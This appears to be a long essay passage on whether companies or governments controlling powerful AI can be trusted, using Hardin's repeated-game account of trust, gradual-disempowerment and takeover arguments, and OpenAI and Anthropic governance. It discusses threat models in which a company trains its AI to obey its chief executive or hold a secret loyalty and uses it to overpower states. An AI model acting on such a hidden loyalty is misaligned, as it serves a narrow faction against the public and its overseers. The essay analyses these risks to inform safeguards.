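| R | A year's profit from customers who stay because it keeps their conversations private | What office-holders gain from a term in which they respect the limits of their power |
| T | What it would earn by selling those conversations | What they would gain by a serious abuse, such as turning an AI surveillance system on the opposition |
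| End of the relationship | Customers leave | Voters remove them |
| δ | How much next year's profit matters now, allowing for the chance that customers leave anyway | How much another term matters now, allowing for the chance that they lose the election anyway |

The discount factor, δ, combines patience with the chance that the relationship will last. Suppose the company values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain today. If it has an 80% chance of keeping its customers for another year, δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and honesty serves its interests slightly better than betrayal. If a new competitor reduces that chance to 75%, δ falls to about 0.71 and betrayal serves its interests better, even though nobody at the company has become less scrupulous.

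Elections produce the same effect. A government with a 60% chance of re-election has a δ of at most 0.6, which is below the threshold in this example. If courts could undo half of what the government would gain from an abuse, T would fall to 20 and the threshold to 0.5, and the same government would behave. The courts would be the reason, since the government would value its relationship with voters no more than before.

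Cooperation also depends on whether the parties know when their relationship will end. Faulkner notes that it unravels once the players can identify a last round. In that round they have no future to protect, so each does better by betraying the other. Because both expect this, good behaviour in the round before can't secure later cooperation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A president in a final term is in a similar position, although a party that hopes to win the next election may restrain him.

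The game so far assumes that customers notice every betrayal. Suppose instead that they notice each one with probability q. A company that betrays them once gains T − R immediately but, with probability q, loses the rest of the relationship, worth δR/(1 − δ). The company does at least as well by staying honest when qδR/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R. If customers notice half of all betrayals, δ must be at least about 0.86. If they notice one in ten, it must be at least about 0.97, which is more patience than most companies have. A steward therefore needs a much stronger interest in the relationship when outsiders cannot see its work.

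People who will deal with someone only once can sometimes rely on an intermediary that has a continuing relationship with that person. Cook recounts the sociologist Carol Heimer's study of "Jane", an organisation that connected women with doctors willing to perform abortions in the years before *Roe v. Wade*, when abortion was illegal. A patient would probably never see the doctor again and could hardly complain to the police. But members of Jane asked the women afterwards how competent and trustworthy the doctor had been. A doctor who treated one patient badly could lose all future referrals from Jane, so each woman had some of the organisation's bargaining power.

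Customers' power matters in the game too, since they can punish a company only if it needs them. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that this kind of trust is just knowledge and power, but *Trust, Distrust, and Power* replies that he oversimplifies considerably.

### Citizens and their governments

Hardin wrote about trust in government for much of his career and concluded that most citizens can't have it. In *Do we want trust in government?* (1999), he separates two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether government helps citizens trust one another. Hobbes thought it did, because people can deal with strangers more safely when the state keeps order, and Hardin says almost nobody except anarchists disagrees. The second is whether citizens can trust the government itself. Locke supposed they could, since he wrote that society gives its governors power with an "express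 or tacit Trust" that they will use it for society's good. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought this theme had virtually disappeared from political theory, but Hardin replies that it has returned and that many writers now assume such trust is possible.

By 2002 Hardin was calling trust in government "conceptually and epistemologically impossible for most citizens in large modern societies" (quoted by Faulkner). The epistemological difficulty is that citizens rarely know what officials' interests are. A voter may know a minister's party and her public promises, but not which job she hopes for next or whom she owes a favour. The conceptual difficulty would remain even if the voter knew all this. On Hardin's account, he can trust the minister only if she wants her relationship with him to continue, and she has no such relationship because she has never heard of him. She wants votes, but his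 single vote matters very little to her.

Hardin argues in *Government without trust* (2007) that citizens can still have confidence in a government by extrapolating from its past performance. A pensioner who has been paid on time every month for twenty years can reasonably expect the next payment without knowing the motives of the people who send it. Hardin doesn't much regret the absence of trust because, like Hume and Madison, he thinks some distrust of government is sensible.

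His argument also applies to companies, at least where they endanger people who aren't their customers. A company that wants to keep its customers has some interest in each large group of them. But it has no relationship with a farmer on another continent whom its model could harm, and the farmer has no business to take elsewhere.

Past performance is also a poor basis for confidence in a steward of dangerous AI. Twenty years of monthly pensions is 240 payments, and any failure would have been obvious within days. Nobody has a comparable record of deciding whether to use a uniquely powerful system against political opponents, and the first bad decision could do most of the damage. A company's long record of keeping its service online is a reason to expect the service to be online tomorrow, but it gives little reason to trust the company with such a system.

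Intermediaries can partly overcome both difficulties. A trade union or a civil liberties group can employ people who study officials' interests, and it deals with the same ministries for decades. It also depends on its members' subscriptions, which gives it a reason to care about what they want. A citizen who can't trust a ministry in Hardin's sense may be able to trust such a group to watch it, much as women could depend on Jane. Hardin's claim can still be true, since it covers only "most citizens", but those citizens are less helpless than it implies.

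### Trifonov and the missing moral motive

Jones objects that self-interest never makes another person's dependence a reason to act. She supports this with a case that Hardin himself took from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for their own profit, and the arrangement works well for both while it lasts. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that the arrangement ever existed. Jones concludes that he was never trustworthy, since his interests only led him for a time to act as if the officer's dependence mattered to him.

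Hardin could accept every detail of this. Once the posting had a known end, the relationship had a last round, and Hardin's account predicts what Trifonov did in it. The officer's mistake was to keep trusting Trifonov when the basis for trust was about to disappear. On this reply, the account still works as a guide to whom to trust and when, but Jones has a point, because most people would say that the officer had found out what Trifonov was like all along.

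Experiments also suggest that people act on more than the hope of future dealings. In the simplest version of the trust game, as Faulkner describes it, an investor has £100 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies what she sends by four, and the stranger can then return as much or as little as he likes. If they play only once, he gains nothing by returning any of it, so an investor who considered only his interests would keep her £100. Yet people generally cooperate even then, and investors think strangers ought to return something. Faulkner takes this cooperation as a sign that people presume there is a right thing to do when someone is relying on them. That seems plausible for strangers and modest sums, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of a board of directors tempted by control of a market.

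Hardin also allows that people can be honest for reasons other than gain. In his book, he calls encapsulated interest one of the most important and commonplace reasons to think someone trustworthy, and he tries to explain why people keep commitments against their own interest. He could add that strangers can check someone's interests more easily than their conscience. Outsiders can look up how a company earns its money and what it would lose if customers left, but they have no similar way to learn whether its chief executive would sacrifice a fortune for them.

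The two accounts imply different tasks for outsiders. Jones suggests designing institutions to encourage conscientiousness in the people who work in them, and to reduce the considerations that compete with it. Her second suggestion is close to lowering T in the game. A company that had legally bound itself to give away any profit above some limit would gain less by betraying the public, and its staff would find it easier to act on whatever conscience they had. Such a rule helps whether Hardin or Jones is right about what trustworthiness is.

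### Is trust in government impossible?

*Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'* (Möllering, 2013) agrees that trust in government may be overrated but argues that Hardin goes too far in calling it impossible or unnecessary. Möllering objects that Hardin treats trust only as perceived trustworthiness, and argues that confidence and distrust aren't simple alternatives to trust. He also thinks researchers could study some of Hardin's assumptions about government as trust in a system. For example, a person who keeps her savings in a bank may have no opinion about anyone at the central bank, but she seems to trust something.

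Hardin would call this confidence, and to some extent the disagreement is about the word, since his impossibility claim depends on his definition of trust. On Hawley's account, trusting someone means relying on her to meet a commitment, so citizens can trust a minister they have never met, because taking office publicly commits her to certain things. But citizens still need some reason to think the minister will keep her commitments, and they still know very little about what she wants.

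Faulkner disagrees with Hardin. He thinks citizens do have grounds to trust officials, in the thin sense of predicting that they will do what their role requires, and that citizens shouldn't want a more personal kind of trust. If I wait for a friend in a café, I expect her to come because I am relying on her. But an official who decided my tax appeal in my favour because I was relying on her would be corrupt. She should decide it on the facts, and treat the next person's case the same way.

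This point counts against encapsulated interest as an ideal for officials, even where it is possible. An official who wants to preserve her relationship with a particular citizen has a motive to favour that citizen, and the citizens most likely to have such relationships are rich or well connected. A steward of dangerous AI that encapsulated the interests of its largest investors would fit Hardin's definition, but the public would have reason to worry about it. Jones's account can handle the case better. She observes that people in some roles have to ignore reasons they would normally act on, as someone distributing famine relief must ignore that one of the hungry is her daughter. A trustworthy official could respond to the public's dependence on her while ignoring the claims of anyone in particular.

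### Levi's trustworthy government

The political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote *Cooperation Without Trust?* with Hardin and Cook, shares some of Hardin's doubts. In *Trustworthy Government* (Levi 2022), she warns that trust is an attitude that can leave people open to being conned. She would rather citizens relied on institutional arrangements that make officials act in the public's interest. But she thinks a government can be trustworthy, and that citizens can judge whether it is trustworthy by its actions.

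Levi holds that a trustworthy government delivers the goods and services it has promised, makes and applies policy by procedures that people consider fair, and has the administrative competence to do this and to catch those who defraud it. Politicians' motives affect how citizens see the government's conduct, but citizens don't have to work out what any official privately wants. When they judge a government trustworthy, they comply with its demands more willingly. Their compliance helps it deliver, which gives them further reason to comply. Levi argues that the reverse happened in the United States, where campaigns to shrink the government left it less able to provide what people expected and so gave them more reason to mistrust it.

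Like O'Neill, she prefers conduct to surveys as evidence of what people think. During the two world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in large numbers and French-speaking Canadians hardly at all. Many Francophones believed that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they worried that they would receive orders in a language not all of them understood. The same government looked trustworthy to one group and, for specific reasons, untrustworthy to another.

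Levi acknowledges that conduct needs careful interpretation. She cites a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 67% of Americans had received a vaccine, 15% had not but were willing, and 18% were resistant. Distrust of institutions played a part, but the unvaccinated mostly cited how they perceived the risks. Some also feared losing work time and pay. Compliance is just as ambiguous, since people also comply because their neighbours do. Levi thinks the federal government was objectively trustworthy about vaccines even though many citizens disbelieved it, so she can't treat willing compliance as proof of trustworthiness or refusal as proof of its absence.

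Her criteria suit a steward of dangerous AI better than Hardin's definition does, because outsiders can check them without any relationship to the steward. They could ask whether a company had done the safety work it promised, whether people at risk had any say in how much risk it took, and whether it could detect misuse by its own staff. Her circle is harder to apply to such a steward. Citizens' cooperation rewards a government for being trustworthy only because the government needs it. The Francophones who stayed at home, for example, deprived Canada of soldiers it could not easily do without.

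## When a steward no longer needs the people it serves

A government that could fight with autonomous weapons would have had less reason to care that French-speaking Canadians stayed out of its army. Hardin's account of trust relies on the same kind of need, because a party that wants nothing from me has no self-interested reason to look after my interests.

### Trusting the stronger party

The political scientist Henry Farrell asks how power affects trust in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a 2004 collection that Hardin edited. He borrows Hardin's example of a gunman who is so sure his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying him that trust is irrelevant. The example concerns the gunman's view of the victim, but the victim also needs to know whether the gunman will shoot after taking his wallet. Encapsulated interest gives him no reason to trust the gunman, because by then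 the gunman will want nothing more from him.

Most unequal relationships are milder than this. A junior engineer can trust a rich employer to pay her if the employer would struggle to replace her. On Hardin's account, a weaker party can trust a stronger one as long as the stronger one would lose something it values by ending the relationship. Farrell applied this point to politics in a blog post, *Trust and interests* (2007), where he wrote that powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones unless someone else can punish them. Some may be noble enough to behave well anyway, but he wouldn't count on it. The balance of power between the same parties can also change. *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution* (Farrell and Knight, 2003) studies districts of small firms that cooperate closely in production, and suggests that changes in power among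 the firms affect how far they trust one another.

In practice, weaker parties often trust stronger ones without much reason. In *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (2015), Schilke, Reimann and Cook ran experiments that varied how much participants depended on each other. The weaker participants consistently trusted their partners more than the stronger ones did, according to Stanford News' *The less powerful are more generous with trust than the powerful* (2015). In an investment game, for example, they entrusted their partners with more money. A purely rational weaker party should instead trust a partner with plenty of alternatives less, because that partner can be expected to value the relationship less. The researchers' explanation is that people who depend on someone powerful hope he is benevolent, and so see him that way even with little or no evidence.

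If the same is true outside the laboratory, the public may trust a steward more as it comes to depend on it more, just as the steward has less reason to deserve that trust. National politics seems to be a counterexample, since only 24% of Americans trusted the federal government in 2014. The researchers suggest that people trust powerful figures who feel close to them, such as local politicians, but not distant ones in Washington, though they had not tested this. Some apparent trust may also be a decision to make the best of a bad situation. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, point out that people may act as if they trust someone they have good reason to distrust. A country with only one supplier of AI defences might well do so.

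### What the steward earns after a betrayal

In the simple repeated game, a steward earns R in each round that it honours trust, or T once for betraying it and nothing afterwards. But a steward with another source of income, or with the power to take what it wants, would still earn some amount D in each round after the betrayal. Like the original game, this version is only an illustration.

Honouring trust in every round is still worth R/(1 − δ), where δ is the steward's discount factor. Betrayal is now worth T immediately and D in every later round, which comes to T + δD/(1 − δ). Honouring trust therefore pays when

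R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δD/(1 − δ), or equivalently R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δD.

The same condition can also take this form:

δ(R − D)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

The left-hand side is what the steward would lose later by betrayal, and the right-hand side is what it would gain immediately. R − D measures how much the steward needs the people it serves, because it is how much worse off the steward would be in each round without their cooperation. When D is less than R, honesty is at least as good for the steward as betrayal if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − D).

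| After a betrayal, the steward earns | R | T | D | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Half of what it earned before | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Nine-tenths of what it earned before | 10 | 40 | 9 | 0.97 |
| As much as it earned before | 10 | 40 | 10 | None |
| Nothing, but the betrayal itself pays ten times as much | 10 | 400 | 0 | 0.975 |

A large T makes honesty harder, but a patient enough steward will still be honest so long as D is below R. Once D reaches R, with T above R, no amount of patience will keep the steward honest. If D is higher than R, patience makes betrayal more attractive. With R at 10, T at 40 and D at 12, a steward with a δ of 0.5 would gain 32 by betrayal, while one with a δ of 0.9 would gain 48, because it gives more weight to the higher payoffs that follow. People who hope that far-sighted leaders will keep AI companies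 honest are assuming that those companies will go on needing the public.

The formula probably understates the danger, because it discounts R and D at the same rate. δ partly reflects the risk that the relationship will end anyway, and a steward that has seized control may have removed that risk. Suppose a government values a gain next term at 95% of its value now and has an 80% chance of re-election, so its δ is 0.76. With R at 10, respecting the limits of its power is worth about 41.7, slightly more than an abuse worth 40. But if the abuse also ends elections, the government multiplies later gains by 0.95 per term instead of 0.76, and each unit of D is worth 19. A D of 0.1 is then enough to make the abuse worth more than respecting the limits.

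### How AI could remove the need

Several writers on AI make much the same point without using Hardin's terms. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. We rarely notice how much this need for our work protects us, because we have never been without it. If AI did the work, people would lose that protection and much of their ability to steer these systems, since strikers would have no leverage and consumers would have less money.

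As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite US consumer spending, which has held steady at about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP, which has been about 60% for over a century. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. People can lose influence this way without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and companies that grow rich by replacing people can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

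The figures show how much the American economy depends on people, but they don't show that this dependence is why people live tolerably well in it. Slave economies also depended on human labour, but slave-owners could get it by force, so in the game's terms their D was high. Dependence protects people when a steward needs cooperation that it can't compel, like that of engineers who can resign or the volunteers whom Canada wanted.

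Unlike the game, the argument also describes drift rather than betrayal. One firm after another replaces its staff, each within its rights, and R falls towards D without anyone breaking a promise. If R fell from 10 to 6 while T stayed at 40 and D at 5, the lowest δ at which honesty is the steward's better choice would rise from 0.86 to 0.97. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption would give institutions time to respond, but the game's result doesn't depend on what happens across the whole economy, only on one steward becoming able to do without the people it serves.

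Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, following OpenAI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Governments funded by oil have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them healthy, because they don't depend on taxing their work. States and companies funded by AI would also have less reason to look after people. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that neglect would not be guaranteed, but that the strong economic incentive to care about ordinary people would be gone. He and Laine propose checking whether this is happening by tracking where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about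 75% of its revenue from oil.

Oil states provide real but mixed evidence. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 a head per year from natural resources, and both had been under the same autocrats since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states, while others mostly enrich themselves. Oman's rulers didn't need their people's taxes, but they still needed to prevent a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would keep protecting people, because a state with powerful AI could spot most threats early and put down an uprising with drones.

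How far a steward's need for people would fall is also uncertain. Drago and Laine rely partly on economic modelling by Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse by default as machines take over more tasks. In another of the model's scenarios, automation stalls before reaching the last tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. People would then still have something to bargain with, though perhaps only after a decade or two of low wages.

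Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, is more worried about force than about income. In *Could a company overpower nations*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, she argues that police forces and armies will need AI to defend people against other AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. When she wrote, the leading companies' models were within a few months of each other. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous capability gap, and only the leader's own system would be good enough to defend against itself. A company that had trained its system to obey the chief executive would then control the police and armies that relied on it. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop its own weapons.

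In the game, this raises both T and D. The prize is power over a state, and whoever wins it no longer needs customers. Cotra's evidence is thinner than that of the other two works. The small gap between companies was an observation, but the rest of her argument depends on how fast AI would improve once it did the research, as she acknowledges. Other writers take the possibility seriously without predicting it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds a company doing so "strikingly plausible". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, sees a tail risk that radical economic concentration will break democratic institutions, but thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

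### What could still restrain the steward

A steward may stay loyal to people it doesn't need because its leaders think that is right. In the game, conscience reduces the payoff from betrayal. With D equal to R, the reduction needed to prevent betrayal would be at least 30 when T is 40, and at least 390 when T is 400. Some people give up a great deal for their principles, and this restraint would survive automation, because a director's conscience doesn't depend on who does the company's work. But automation would leave far fewer people whose consciences could restrain the company. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to replace leaders who hold back with leaders who don't. That pressure is weakest on a company with a long lead, which is best placed to act on its leaders' scruples. The public would therefore be relying on the character of a handful of people at the company it had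 most reason to fear.

Staff who can refuse have been a more dependable protection. Historically, anyone who wanted to run a company or launch a coup needed thousands of people to cooperate. Suppose a scheme needs 1,000 people, and each has a 99% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If the scheme needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%. The true difference is smaller, because real people take their cue from their colleagues and a few refusals don't always stop a scheme. Even so, refusals are much less likely to stop a leader who needs few people.

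This protection disappears if AI does the staff's work. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior employees, then dismiss the ones they have, and then work upwards until only the top executives remain. A few firms might eventually do without executives too. Drago and Laine admit that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, and that people may keep an advantage in long-range planning and local knowledge. But an abusive steward would only have to automate the jobs of people who might refuse to cooperate.

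The AI itself might refuse. Cotra proposes legally requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to make it hard for a chief executive to train in a secret loyalty. This could restore some of the protection that staff provided, but it would be more brittle. Employees have different upbringings, but copies of one model share the same training, so they will probably all refuse or all comply. The protection would depend on whether the training worked and whether anyone tampered with it, which Cotra says a third party would have to check.

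Rival powers can keep D low even if the steward has no human staff. Hardin notes in *Distrust* that nuclear deterrence kept relations between the United States and the Soviet Union stable for four decades although neither trusted the other. But rivals need time to organise. *Will there be an AI hegemon* points out that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon often succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and typically failed once they slowed down and the countries they threatened could form coalitions. A company or country that pulled ahead over ten years would face such a coalition, but one that did so in a few months might not. Cotra doubts that governments could keep several AI companies evenly matched, because this would be hard to engineer and a closer race leaves less time for safety work. She would rather make companies sell any model they use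 internally, so that none could keep a better one for itself.

Rivals protect the public only where their interests match the public's. Deterrence discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking America, but it did little for Soviet dissidents. According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition is also one of the main forces pushing people out of the economy. Rivalry between stewards can therefore reduce what a steward would gain by seizing power, but it can also make each steward need people less.

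Commitments made before the advantage arrives have worked at least once. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and an active press. Its people now own a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Norway fits a wider pattern. The economists Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already strongly democratic largely escaped this.

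A promise alone would not do the same for a steward of AI, because once D reaches R the steward loses nothing by breaking it. The commitment has to change the payoff from betrayal. In the example where D was 12, a law that reliably took away more than half of the steward's later gains would reduce D to 5, making honesty the better choice again for any steward with a δ of at least 0.86. Such a law still works after the steward automates its staff, but it may not work once the police are automated too. If the officers who enforce a court's order rely on the steward's own AI, the steward can decide whether they succeed. The state would need a means of enforcement that the steward did not supply.

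Companies have more reason to accept limits of this kind while nobody knows which of them will lead. A company that thinks it has a one in five chance of winning the race also thinks it has a four in five chance of living under another company's power. This gives it a selfish reason to want limits on the winner, but it loses that reason once it is clearly ahead.

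## Whether an institution can be trustworthy

A company that accepts limits while the AI race is still open may have a new chief executive, a new board and mostly new staff by the time it is ahead. If outsiders can still count on it to respect those limits, something must have lasted through the changes, perhaps the character of the people it hires, the rules they work under, or a commitment that belongs to the company itself. Philosophers mostly start from trust between two people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most of them think trust in an institution makes sense only if it shares important features with trust between people. It isn't obvious that it does, since a company has no conscience and can't feel ashamed.

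### Is reliability enough?

Hawley's commitment account seems to suit organisations well, but she doubted that we need a notion of trustworthiness to judge them. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she asks what people would lose if they judged companies only as reliable or unreliable, as they judge cars, and tentatively answers that they wouldn't lose much. She doesn't try to prove that a company can't be trustworthy.

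A person who tells me something takes responsibility for its truth, and I may insult her by refusing to believe it. A company's statement that its model is safe comes from internal procedures, and doubting it need not insult anyone. Hawley compares such a statement to a reading from a complex machine. The designers, operators and maintenance staff are responsible for keeping the machine accurate, though none of them personally vouches for the reading. If the reading is wrong, people can resent whoever was careless without knowing who it was, just as they can resent whoever wrote graffiti on their front door.

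In her best argument, Hawley points out that individuals have no general duty to be reliable. She can't require anyone to read all her published works, for example, so we need the word "trustworthy" to pick out the matters in which a person does owe us reliability. But the public can simply require its institutions, or at least its public ones, to be reliable in whatever respects matter to it. This approach is attractive for AI because regulators can test a company's safeguards much more easily than its sincerity.

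Judging a company by its record works less well for decisions it has not faced before, such as whether to give up a decisive lead. For those decisions, outsiders have to ask why the company has behaved well so far.

### Commitments that belong to an organisation

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof and tries to meet it. He argues that the difference between reliance and trust applies to institutions too, since a corrupt politician may rely on the failure of the anti-corruption authorities without trusting them.

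For Bennett, trust is confidence that someone will act because of a commitment. Suppose a friend forgets that she promised to meet me at the pub, but comes anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. She has done what she said she would, but not because of her promise to me.

On this view, an organisation can deserve trust if it can make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons others give it. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts or open a regulated factory, and they can work out what those commitments require. A trade union may change its strategy because members point out a concern it has overlooked. None of this requires a company to have feelings. Bennett concedes that Hawley's doubts about resenting companies themselves, including BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, have some merit.

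He also argues that an organisation's commitments aren't just those of its members. People can stay confident in an institution when its staff change. They can also believe every official in a ministry is honest but expect the ministry to fail because it is badly organised.

Bennett's example of a factory rumoured to be polluting the local water exposes a weakness in Hawley's comparison with a machine. Residents can test the waste water themselves, read the evidence the company gives its regulator, or take the company at its word. If they take its word, they risk being misled by how it presents the facts. Unlike a dial, a company can leave an alarming result out of a safety report. Hawley could fairly reply that particular people left it out and are to blame, but the residents still need to know whether they can believe what the company says, whoever drafted it.

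According to Clark (2024), a business takes on an obligation when it offers its own reliability as a reason for others to act. A company that tells hospitals they can depend on its model has made such an offer and so has taken on an obligation. Whether anyone inside the company will act on that obligation when doing so becomes expensive depends partly on how the company is organised.

### Hume's composition

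In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume wrote that government consists of people with all the usual human infirmities, and yet is "a composition" that in some measure escapes them. He had in mind people's tendency to prefer a small gain now to a larger one later. Government puts a few people in positions where enforcing justice is in their immediate interest. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. Government gets the meadow drained, using officials who have the same weakness as the neighbours.

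An institution can be more reliable than its members. Suppose three reviewers each have an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a model is safe, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if all three depend on the same briefing from the chief executive, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the improvement disappears.

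Rules also need people to apply them. Hawley cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker's view that an institution can't be virtuous apart from the people in it. If an institution's trustworthiness lies in its arrangement, that arrangement includes whoever operates it and whoever can change it.

### Showing trustworthiness to strangers

An institution could have honest staff, real commitments and sensible rules without outsiders being able to tell. In *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, Alfano and Huijts use Jones's term "rich trustworthiness" for being trustworthy and also able to signal reliably what one can be trusted with. Friends learn whom to trust by gossiping and laughing together, but a government agency can't do this with every citizen. Declaring good intentions can even reduce trust. In one study of plans to store carbon dioxide underground, people trusted companies less when the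 companies gave environmental reasons for the plans than when they gave the reasons people expected of a company.

Alfano and Huijts recommend three policies, which they call voice, response and diversity. Voice means giving the people affected a real say in decisions. Response means answering their concerns honestly and in time, instead of telling them what managers think they should know. Diversity means having people of different backgrounds and values at every level, especially the top. A trusted organisation can also vouch for a less trusted one by making itself accountable if the other fails.

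They support the first policy with survey experiments, also about carbon storage. Respondents trusted the decision-makers more when both industry and environmental groups had a say. When only one of them did, trust didn't rise, even if respondents trusted that group.

Giving people a say may well make an institution more trustworthy, since its managers will know more about the harm they could do. But the experiments measured trust, not whether decisions improved, so a company might gain just as much trust by consulting people and then ignoring them. Alfano and Huijts call this "window dressing" and warn that it destroys trust if people notice. In a Dutch carbon storage project, a professor's critical report allegedly never reached the decision-makers. Anyone judging an AI company's consultations should therefore ask for an example of a decision that one of them changed.

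### What a fiduciary owes

Courts have dealt for centuries with people who hold power on someone else's behalf. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, has undertaken to act for another and must do so loyally. Fiduciaries must avoid conflicts of interest, must not profit from their position without permission, and must account for what they have done. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease on a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him give the child the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. In the repeated game, the rule against profiting removes T, the gain from betrayal, without requiring anyone to prove a loss.

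Baier's account of trust as reliance on another's goodwill has influenced writing on fiduciary law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a trustee who dislikes the beneficiary can still do everything the law requires. Fiduciary status creates a commitment and a penalty for breaking it. It doesn't make anyone competent or honest, and it protects only those to whom the fiduciary owes the duty.

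OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but ordinary people can't sue to enforce it. Directors of a typical company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and fulfilling those duties sometimes harms the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

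OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, including those its models might harm. But under Delaware law, the directors owe those people no enforceable duty. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth.

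### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board had a duty to pursue the non-profit's mission rather than serve investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, but the board appointed someone else as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal.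 Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review of Sam Altman's firing. The firm found that the old board had acted within its powers and had fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or finances. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, a member of the old board, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI didn't publish the full review, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

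The episode is awkward for Bennett's view because it is hard to say what "OpenAI" was committed to that weekend. The board had the legal right to interpret the mission, but nearly everyone who could carry it out disagreed with the board. Hume's kind of analysis explains more. The rules gave the directors control of the chief executive's job, but not of the staff, money or computers, and without these there was little for them to govern. Staff may be able to stop an abusive leader by refusing to cooperate, but here they refused to cooperate with the leader's overseers. They may have been right about Altman, but many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

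In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security, and that a foundation committee could halt releases. These commitments are real improvements on paper, and the two attorneys general now have reason to watch whether the company keeps them. But all but one of the foundation's directors initially sat on the corporation's board as well, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Staff and investors could also still walk out again under the new rules.

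### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how a special class of shares lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, the Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

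The trustees can't manage the company or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release or replace the chief executive, they have to work through the directors they choose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company must also warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

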